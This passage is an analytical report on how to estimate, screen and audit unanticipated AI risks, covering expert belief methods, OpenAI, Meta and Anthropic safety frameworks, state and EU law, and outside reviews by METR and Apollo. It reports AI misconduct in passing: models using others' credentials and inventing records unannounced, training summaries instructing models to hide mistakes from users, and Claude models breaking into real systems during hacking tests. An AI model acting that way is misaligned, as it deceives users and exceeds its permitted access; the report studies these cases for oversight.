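How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess. But only one side out of six definitely has a star, so the evidence for rolling one amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this the belief in a star. Two sides are definitely blank, which leaves 4/6 as the plausibility, the share that the evidence has not ruled out. In general,

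belief = C
plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

where C is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, N is the strength of the evidence that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Lohn converts these numbers into a probability by dividing C by C + N, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 gives a 25% probability of catastrophe. So does an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. A government might ask the first expert how to reduce the danger, and pay for more research before relying on the second.

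The method can also help explain disagreements. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI gave a probability of existential catastrophe 250 times as high as a group of sceptics did. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled this. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers ask experts how likely they think a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how strong the evidence against it is.

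Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32, while another gives 0.042 for both. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that experts may be no better at judging belief than probability.

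Plausibility can also sound more alarming than it should. A disaster that nobody has studied has a plausibility of 1, because there is no evidence against it. Quoting the belief alongside the plausibility helps prevent this misunderstanding.

### Which estimates apply to extinction

Only two of these methods deal with types of failure that nobody has listed: the Good–Turing formula, which estimates the chance of meeting a new type, and the two-team comparison, which estimates how many types are missing. The rule of three and forecasts of rare behaviour estimate how often an already identified failure happens. None of these methods measures how much damage a new failure would do.

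That limit matters most for existential risk. Li and colleagues point out that sampling can't bound expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Suppose each use of an AI system had a one in 10 billion chance of starting a chain of events that killed everyone. With ten million uses a day, the chance of extinction within a year would be about 31%. To rule out a rate that high with the rule of three, testers would need 30 billion clean trials, and they would have to recognise the start of the chain without letting it continue.

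Analysts can apply Ord's formula and Lohn's belief and plausibility directly to extinction, but they have to supply the numbers from judgement. The counting methods can inform one of those judgements. A claim that AI poses almost no existential risk usually depends on the assumption that analysts have found all the serious ways an existential catastrophe could happen. If two independent teams list the routes to extinction and few of the routes match, that assumption is probably false, and P(not A) should be much higher than 1 in 1,000. If the lists match closely, the assumption is more believable, although they may match only because the teams read the same books.

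## Choosing which risks to act on and preparing for the rest

A thorough search will produce more candidate risks than any government or company can prepare for, and it will still miss some. Analysts need a way to decide which candidates deserve money and attention. Officials also need precautions that would help against risks nobody has identified.

### Screening a candidate risk

An analyst can get from a worrying story to a decision in five steps:

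1. Write down the mechanism, from today's systems to the final harm, including who acts at each point and why nobody stops them.
2. Name the weakest step. A chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely step, so one step with a 1 in 1,000 chance limits the whole story to 1 in 1,000.
3. Ask whether people could reverse the harm, both at the end and at each step on the way.
4. Ask whether a warning would come in time, by comparing the time between the first clear sign and the point of no return with the time people need to respond.
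5. Find the cheapest observation that would change the judgement.

The last two steps resemble questions in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short guide for policymakers. The guide suggests asking anyone who proposes an AI policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether they expect to see that evidence while there is still time to act.

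The table applies the steps to a slow candidate and a sudden one. In the slow one, organisations hand decisions to AI until people can't take them back. In the sudden one, an AI research system discovers a cheap way to enrich uranium in an ordinary workshop.

| | Gradual loss of power | Cheap enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Competition rewards handing over decisions, and people lose the means to object | The method leaks, many small groups build bombs, and repeated attacks prevent rebuilding |
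| Weakest step | Nobody ever reverses the loss | Such a method is possible at all |
| Could people reverse it? | Yes at first, but it gets harder | Not once the method is public |
| Would a warning come in time? | Signs may appear for years without forcing a decision | There may be only weeks between discovery and leak |
| Cheapest useful observation | Can a public office work for a week without AI? | Do known physical limits rule the method out? |

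A slow danger doesn't always leave enough time to respond. If the signs that people are losing influence become clear five years before the point of no return, but a government needs eight years to train people to do the work again, the warning would come three years too late.

The observations cost little compared with the programmes they might justify or prevent. One office that fails the drill may just have planned badly, but failures across many offices that had orders to stay independent of AI would make a permanent loss of power more plausible. A few physicists with security clearance could work out which obstacles to enrichment follow from the laws of physics and which are only difficult engineering. If the laws of physics alone prevent it, the analyst can drop the candidate.

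Given these answers, it seems reasonable to start the drills now and to spend nothing on cheap enrichment until the physicists report. Someone other than the person who proposed the candidate should identify its weakest step, because the proposer has probably stopped noticing it.

### What OpenAI and Meta choose to track

AI companies already screen risks in their safety frameworks, the published policies that say which dangers they will measure and guard against. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

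- **Plausible:** someone can identify a path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
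- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible would repair it.

Three areas qualify for full tracking by OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI studies five others, which it calls "research categories", without fully tracking them. These include a model deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and copying itself without help.

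Gradual loss of power would probably fail the "measurable" test, because examining a single model can't show how far a country depends on AI. It could pass the last criterion, which includes slow harms if they are irreparable, but someone would have to establish that the loss was permanent, which is the weakest step in the argument for this risk. It might also not count as severe, because OpenAI's definition covers only casualties and economic damage, and people could lose all influence over their future while nobody died and the economy grew.

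Cheap uranium enrichment fails for a different reason. Its effects would be sudden and severe, but OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, but cheap enrichment would remove that difficulty.

None of the four criteria in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a separate test of measurability, but the framework counts a risk as plausible only if Meta can define a scenario to simulate, which has much the same effect. Meta says that the framework may not cover harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and that other company processes deal with these.

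To address loss of control, Meta tracks whether people are losing the ability to evaluate models before release or to monitor them in use, rather than trying to list the possible disasters. This approach depends less on foresight. Many different failures would have to get past one of those controls, so it could catch a danger that nobody has named. It would do little about gradual loss of power, which could happen with well-tested models that did what their owners wanted.

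There is a good case for narrow criteria, because a company has to decide whether to release a particular model on a particular day, and without a test it can't tell when the model has become too dangerous. OpenAI says it chose strict criteria so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 partly because it thought many of the solutions had to come from society, which could also be said of the solutions to gradual loss of power.

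In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The objection is strongest against "measurable", since a serious risk can fail that criterion just because nobody has developed a test for it. The policy's research categories are a partial answer, because OpenAI promises to develop tests for them.

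Both sets of criteria were still current in early December 2026. Meta announced its version in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The companion document has a section on harmful manipulation, so OpenAI again covers a subject close to persuasion there.

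OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing version to give a model the highest rating for cyberattack, "Critical", for the first time. No replacement had appeared by early December.

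Constantin also reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that start only when a model reaches a threshold depend on somebody noticing that it has.

### Three views of AI's future

How much to spend on any of these risks depends partly on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes three views. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and the use of systems that don't work well enough. People who hold the "normal technology" view compare AI to electricity or steam, and worry about fragile systems, people who trust machines too much, and dangerous abilities spreading to more users. On the "autonomous power" view, today's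 systems may lead to ones far more capable than people, which could concentrate power or escape control.

The second view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They used "normal" to object to treating AI like a separate species with a will of its own, not to suggest that it would be unimportant.

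A planner who prepares for only one future may do very badly if a different one occurs. Robust decision making lets planners work without first agreeing on which future is most likely. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, often thousands simulated on a computer, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most futures to one that is best in a single future.

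One way to define "acceptably" uses regret, the difference between a plan's loss in some future and the smallest loss that any plan could have achieved there. In this invented example, each loss includes the cost of the plan:

| Plan | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clear evidence | 0 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Build resilience | 5 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
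| Pause development for years | 25 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Build resilience and prepare to pause | 8 | 13 | 45 | 8 |

The last plan isn't the best in any of the three futures. In the "autonomous power" future, for example, it loses 45, compared with 40 for a long pause. But its largest regret across the three futures is only 8.

However, the method doesn't determine how bad the worst future would be. If the losses under "autonomous power" were 100 times as large, the last plan would lose 4,500 in that future and the long pause would lose 4,000. The last plan's largest regret would then rise to 500, while the long pause's would stay at 25. When one possible loss is extinction, the most alarming view can determine the choice of plan by itself, and people who think that future is impossible will reasonably refuse to include it.

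The last plan also requires someone to know when to pause. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends that governments watch a few indicators and decide in advance how to act on them. The indicators include how quickly organisations adopt AI, how long systems can work alone, and how much AI contributes to research.

### Precautions that need no named threat

| Measure | Failures it helps with | Where it fails |
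|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Misbehaviour that people notice and can stop | The harm is hidden, or complete before anyone reacts |
| Backup systems | Breakdown of a widely used model | The backup has the same fault |
| Reversible deployment | Bad results that appear soon after a change | The effects have already spread outside the system |
| Retained human skills | Long outages and growing dependence on AI | The work is too fast or difficult for people |
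| Slower release and pauses | Any failure that extra time would help people find or prevent | Nobody uses the time well, or a rival goes ahead |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour may be soon enough to stop an agent that is exploring a network, but too late if the agent has already published a dangerous method.

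Backup systems help only to the extent that they fail independently of the main system. Suppose a hospital's main system and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both will fail on about 1 day in 10,000. If both systems run on the same AI model, and 10% of each system's failures come from a fault in that model that disables both, they will fail together on about 1 day in 900.

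With reversible deployment, an organisation introduces AI in stages and keeps the old system ready until it trusts the new one. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights. An organisation also can't go back if the staff who ran the old system leave. People keep their skills only if they practise, as airline pilots do when they fly without the autopilot, so an employer has to pay them to do work that a machine could do more cheaply.

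These precautions may already be falling behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming part of the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among decades-old cybersecurity problems. It argues that AI has given defenders a brief advantage over attackers, which they should use to fix such weaknesses.

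Slowing down is the broadest precaution because it gives people time to find problems they weren't looking for, but it also holds up other work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's precautions to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Many other projects had to wait for more secure computers, and OpenAI prioritized safety research, which suggests that the precautions had delayed some of that too.

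A company that slows down alone may fall behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, but said its decision was unrelated to any security incident.

OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough each time a model was about to pass a limit. Such a limit could apply before anyone had identified a particular danger, unlike the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand.

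The proposal depends on a fair measure of ability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. According to InfoCom, Pachocki admitted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become much more capable while their measured ability stayed below the limit.

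### Prevention or resilience?

A simple formula shows where the two approaches differ:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of a disaster × chance that people never recover from it

If there is a 10% chance of a disaster and a 20% chance that people never recover from it, the chance of a disaster with no recovery is 2%. Halving either number reduces this to 1%, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to reduce. But if recovery is impossible, as it is after extinction, the second number is 100%, and only prevention can help, not preparations such as backup power stations.

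The best argument for prevention is that people may get no second chance. In a post covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says nobody should let AI improve itself without human direction until they can do it safely. Otherwise, AI might advance faster than people could understand or supervise, and they could lose practical control of its development. Incident response would be little help then, because it only works if people can still respond.

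Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the strongest case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove these obstacles and people who defend institutions as they are. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

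Resilience helps even when nobody has predicted the disaster. A hospital that can work without its AI system can keep running whether the system fails because of a cyberattack, a faulty update or a cause that nobody has thought of. Resilience can also prevent disasters by stopping small failures from growing. Prevention aimed at a specific danger doesn't help if analysts have identified the wrong one, and some preventive measures, such as limiting powerful AI to a few organisations, create new dangers.

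Much of the disagreement is about time. If organisations take decades to adapt to AI, people will see many failures and learn from them before any become irreversible. The warning from Pendleton and colleagues weakens this argument because it suggests that institutions may adopt AI quickly and be slow to make it safe. But believers in "autonomous power" would have a reason to worry less if society repeatedly took decisions back from AI after something went wrong.

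The Federation of American Scientists recommends both prevention and resilience, and warns that resilience should not become an excuse for failing to prevent avoidable risks. That seems right for dangers people can name. The hardest dangers to handle are unnamed and irreversible, because people can't target them in advance or recover afterwards. Only slower development, pauses and general limits on AI capabilities offer much protection against such dangers, and companies find these measures the most costly.

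### The costs of false alarms and of publishing ideas

Most alarms about rare events will be false, even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI agent's tasks involves serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 99% of those tasks but also 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tasks, it will flag 99 that involve serious misconduct and 999 that don't, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. Each false alarm interrupts useful work, and staff may learn to ignore the monitor.

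A precaution can still be worth taking when the alarm is probably false. It pays on average if

chance the danger is real > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

If a two-week pause costs $200 million and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that disaster is above 1 in 500. By the same calculation, any precaution would be worthwhile if extinction counted as an unlimited loss, so an analyst should have to explain how extinction could happen, and identify the weakest step in that explanation, before including it.

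Sceptics also worry that alarming stories distract from ordinary remedies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors have long criticised environmental predictions of catastrophe, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and require less sweeping measures. The authors say they have no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, but accept that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Their argument supports better computer security, which would help on all three views of AI, but AI could still be an exception to the pattern they see in past risks.

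Publishing a candidate risk can help people who want to cause harm. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance openness with security. According to IT-Online, OpenAI argues that sharing examples of misbehaviour lets others investigate the same problems and test its explanations. In one example, models in training wrote summaries to help them continue long tasks, and added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Publishing this example lets other developers search their own models' summaries for similar instructions, and gives criminals almost no useful information.

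The details of a working method for cheap uranium enrichment would help a bomb maker far more than the public. Inspectors would need to know which signs of a secret programme they could no longer rely on, but few of them would need to know the method itself.

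## Checking whether a developer has searched for new risks

OpenAI and Meta use inclusion criteria to decide which dangers to track, but the criteria apply only to dangers somebody has already proposed. To judge how hard a company has searched for new ones, outsiders can read its commitments and sometimes the findings of reviewers it has given access. Some laws now require companies to disclose part of this information.

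### Grading twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They gave lower scores for tentative wording such as "we may consider" than for commitments such as "we will". A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more.

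The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%, the highest overall score. OpenAI came second with 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company with the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve companies could have improved a great deal by adopting provisions that others already had.

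One criterion is whether a company commits to open-ended red teaming, or something similar, to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed. Every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process meant to discover them. No company clearly committed to using its red teams' findings to revise its account of how harm could happen.

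A few companies did better at looking for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having a process for this, and Meta scored 75% for saying how it would add a new risk to its assessments. Most of the others scored 10% or less on both.

A company can have this weakness and still get a high overall score. With full marks in the other three groups and nothing for identifying risks, it would score 75%, more than double Anthropic's total. The scores on individual criteria are therefore more useful to anyone interested in unanticipated risks.

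### Promises and practice

SaferAI graded companies' published commitments, and what a company does may be better or worse than what it promises. For example, xAI promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

OpenAI seems to search for new risks better than its score indicates. *How we measure alignment* describes OpenAI's "auditor" agents, which change a model's tasks and surroundings and adapt their next attempt to what it does. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an auditor finds a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, staff write a new test for it.

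This does search for unlisted failures, but only those that show up in a model's behaviour. It would not find, for example, that a country had become too dependent on well-behaved AI. OpenAI could also stop the search at any time without breaking a promise in its framework. Stelling and colleagues similarly gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red teaming that it described in 2022, because the work may have been a single experiment.

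The scores also measure whether a company has documented a process, not how well the process works. A company could earn a high score for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold were so high that no model would reach it until it was too late to prevent harm.

The ranking deserves some caution. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the grading. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20% and 5%, partly because it counted evidence beyond the frameworks. The near-zero marks for finding new risks are more believable than the ranking, because all twelve companies got them and anyone can check whether the frameworks promise to look for such risks.

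### What newer frameworks changed

SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and keeps a public roadmap of its safety plans. It also says it will work towards regular outside review of the risk reports.

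Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, objected that the new policy drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Replacing firm promises with regular reports has some benefit for someone checking a search. A risk report can show what the company considered and what it missed, while a promise to look for new risks doesn't show whether anybody looked. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies weaken their frameworks without saying what changed or why, and the reports help with this problem too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. One change concerns the threshold for biological weapons, which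 used to cover models that give attackers significant help and now covers only models that can stand in for scarce human experts, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian-language news article.

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework was still in force in early December, so its low score for finding new risks still applies.

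### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues reported that most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, but a few governments had begun to require parts of it.

The European Union has gone furthest in addressing new risks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

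The Code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory also has to list other possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and work out which of them are systemic. The evidence it uses should include incidents and near misses. This second duty is open-ended, but the company writes the list, so regulators still need some way to tell whether a short list reflects a lack of risks or a careless search.

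California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a closed definition. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
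- evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's definition would exclude the hypothetical $400 billion power-grid disaster, in which AI agents misjudged the load in cold weather, even though the damage was 400 times the threshold. The agents didn't help anyone make a weapon, commit a crime themselves or escape human control. A signatory to the EU Code would have had to consider whether such a failure belonged on its list of risks. California's definition also excludes a gradual loss of human power, because it requires a single incident.

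New York's RAISE Act also limits its definition to particular kinds of harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes as similar, takes effect the same day.

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary, and they help only once a company has recognised an incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

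Illinois has the strictest audit rules of the three states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the state is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. An audit will reveal little about new risks if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

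California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fines apply to a company's own commitments, companies have a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei again cited flexibility in its defence. State duties may not last, since Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

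### What an outside reviewer can establish

In its August report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of mid-July 2026. One of its eight supporting claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, this reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would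 have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can test whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but can't find a problem the company has overlooked or rule out a hidden tendency that its tests failed to catch.

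For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the records that would have exposed the fault. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out during this period and did not treat the platforms as a source of risk, and readers could not have spotted the gap from its arguments.

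Once Anthropic found the fault, it had a model search the conversations. The model picked out 1,197 suspicious ones, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear malicious use but rightly concluded that other undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the company's four risk ratings went up in August, though neither rose above "low".

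Preparing for a review can uncover incidents that a developer's earlier search missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

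The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. Because the search looked for only one kind of failure, it is strong evidence about break-ins over the internet but weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

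METR got more access for its next review, studying internal data and interviewing employees over about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give.

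### Who controls the review

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions. The right to veto still matters because readers never see the reviews that companies block. None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

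Newer agreements are better in some respects. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will also publish the questions it couldn't assess, which readers need to judge how far the search went. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

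Apollo will test four claims, all about whether a model could secretly work against its developer. These are worth testing, but if both sides agree on the questions beforehand, the assessors may have little time to look for dangers neither side thought of. An agreement could set aside some of the assessors' time to investigate whatever they find strange.

Another difficulty is that evaluators may not be independent of the developer. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should not have significant commercial ties to the companies they examine. Accenture may do the job well, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome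 finding than a nonprofit that funds its own work.

### A checklist for judging a search

A reader can put the same seven questions to any safety framework or risk report. Meta's 2025 framework makes a fair test because it scored better than most on looking for new risks after release:

| Question | A good answer | Meta's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What was the baseline list? | A dated list, detailed enough to show what would count as new | Cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, with concrete scenarios |
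| Which methods did the company use? | Several that start from different places | Threat modelling and workshops, but "exact format may vary" |
| Who took part? | Named fields of expertise, including outsiders | Outside experts "where relevant" |
| What did they assume? | Assumptions written down beside each risk | Possible causes of each harm, without published probabilities |
| What surprised them? | Examples of risks that were not on the first list | None |
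| What did they exclude, and why? | A reason for each rejected risk | General criteria, without explaining how the excluded risks failed them |
| What would start a new search? | Specific events, such as a new ability or a near miss | Periodic exercises with no stated interval, and a model able to carry out a listed scenario |

Meta gives a clear answer to the first question and partial answers to most of the others, with the last answer perhaps the weakest. Meta would have searched again for new dangers when a model could carry out, from beginning to end, a scenario the company had already identified. A model that did something alarming outside cyberattack and weapons would not have met that condition, and nobody outside the company knew when the next periodic exercise was due.

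A company writes its framework before most of the searching happens, so it is a little unfair to expect surprises there rather than in later reports. Anthropic's August report does better. In it, the company admits to the broken filters and other failures, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report also lists the limitations of its case on misalignment and what it leaves out of scope.

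Anthropic asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the report. The review described the report as mostly candid but objected that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic published this objection, which was a good sign of openness, although a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

A company could answer all seven questions without searching very hard. One way to check is to wait for something to go wrong and see whether the earlier record mentioned its cause. Anthropic's February report fails that test on the contractor platforms. A single miss proves little, because no search finds everything, but if a company's internal tools keep surprising it, its next search should start with those tools.
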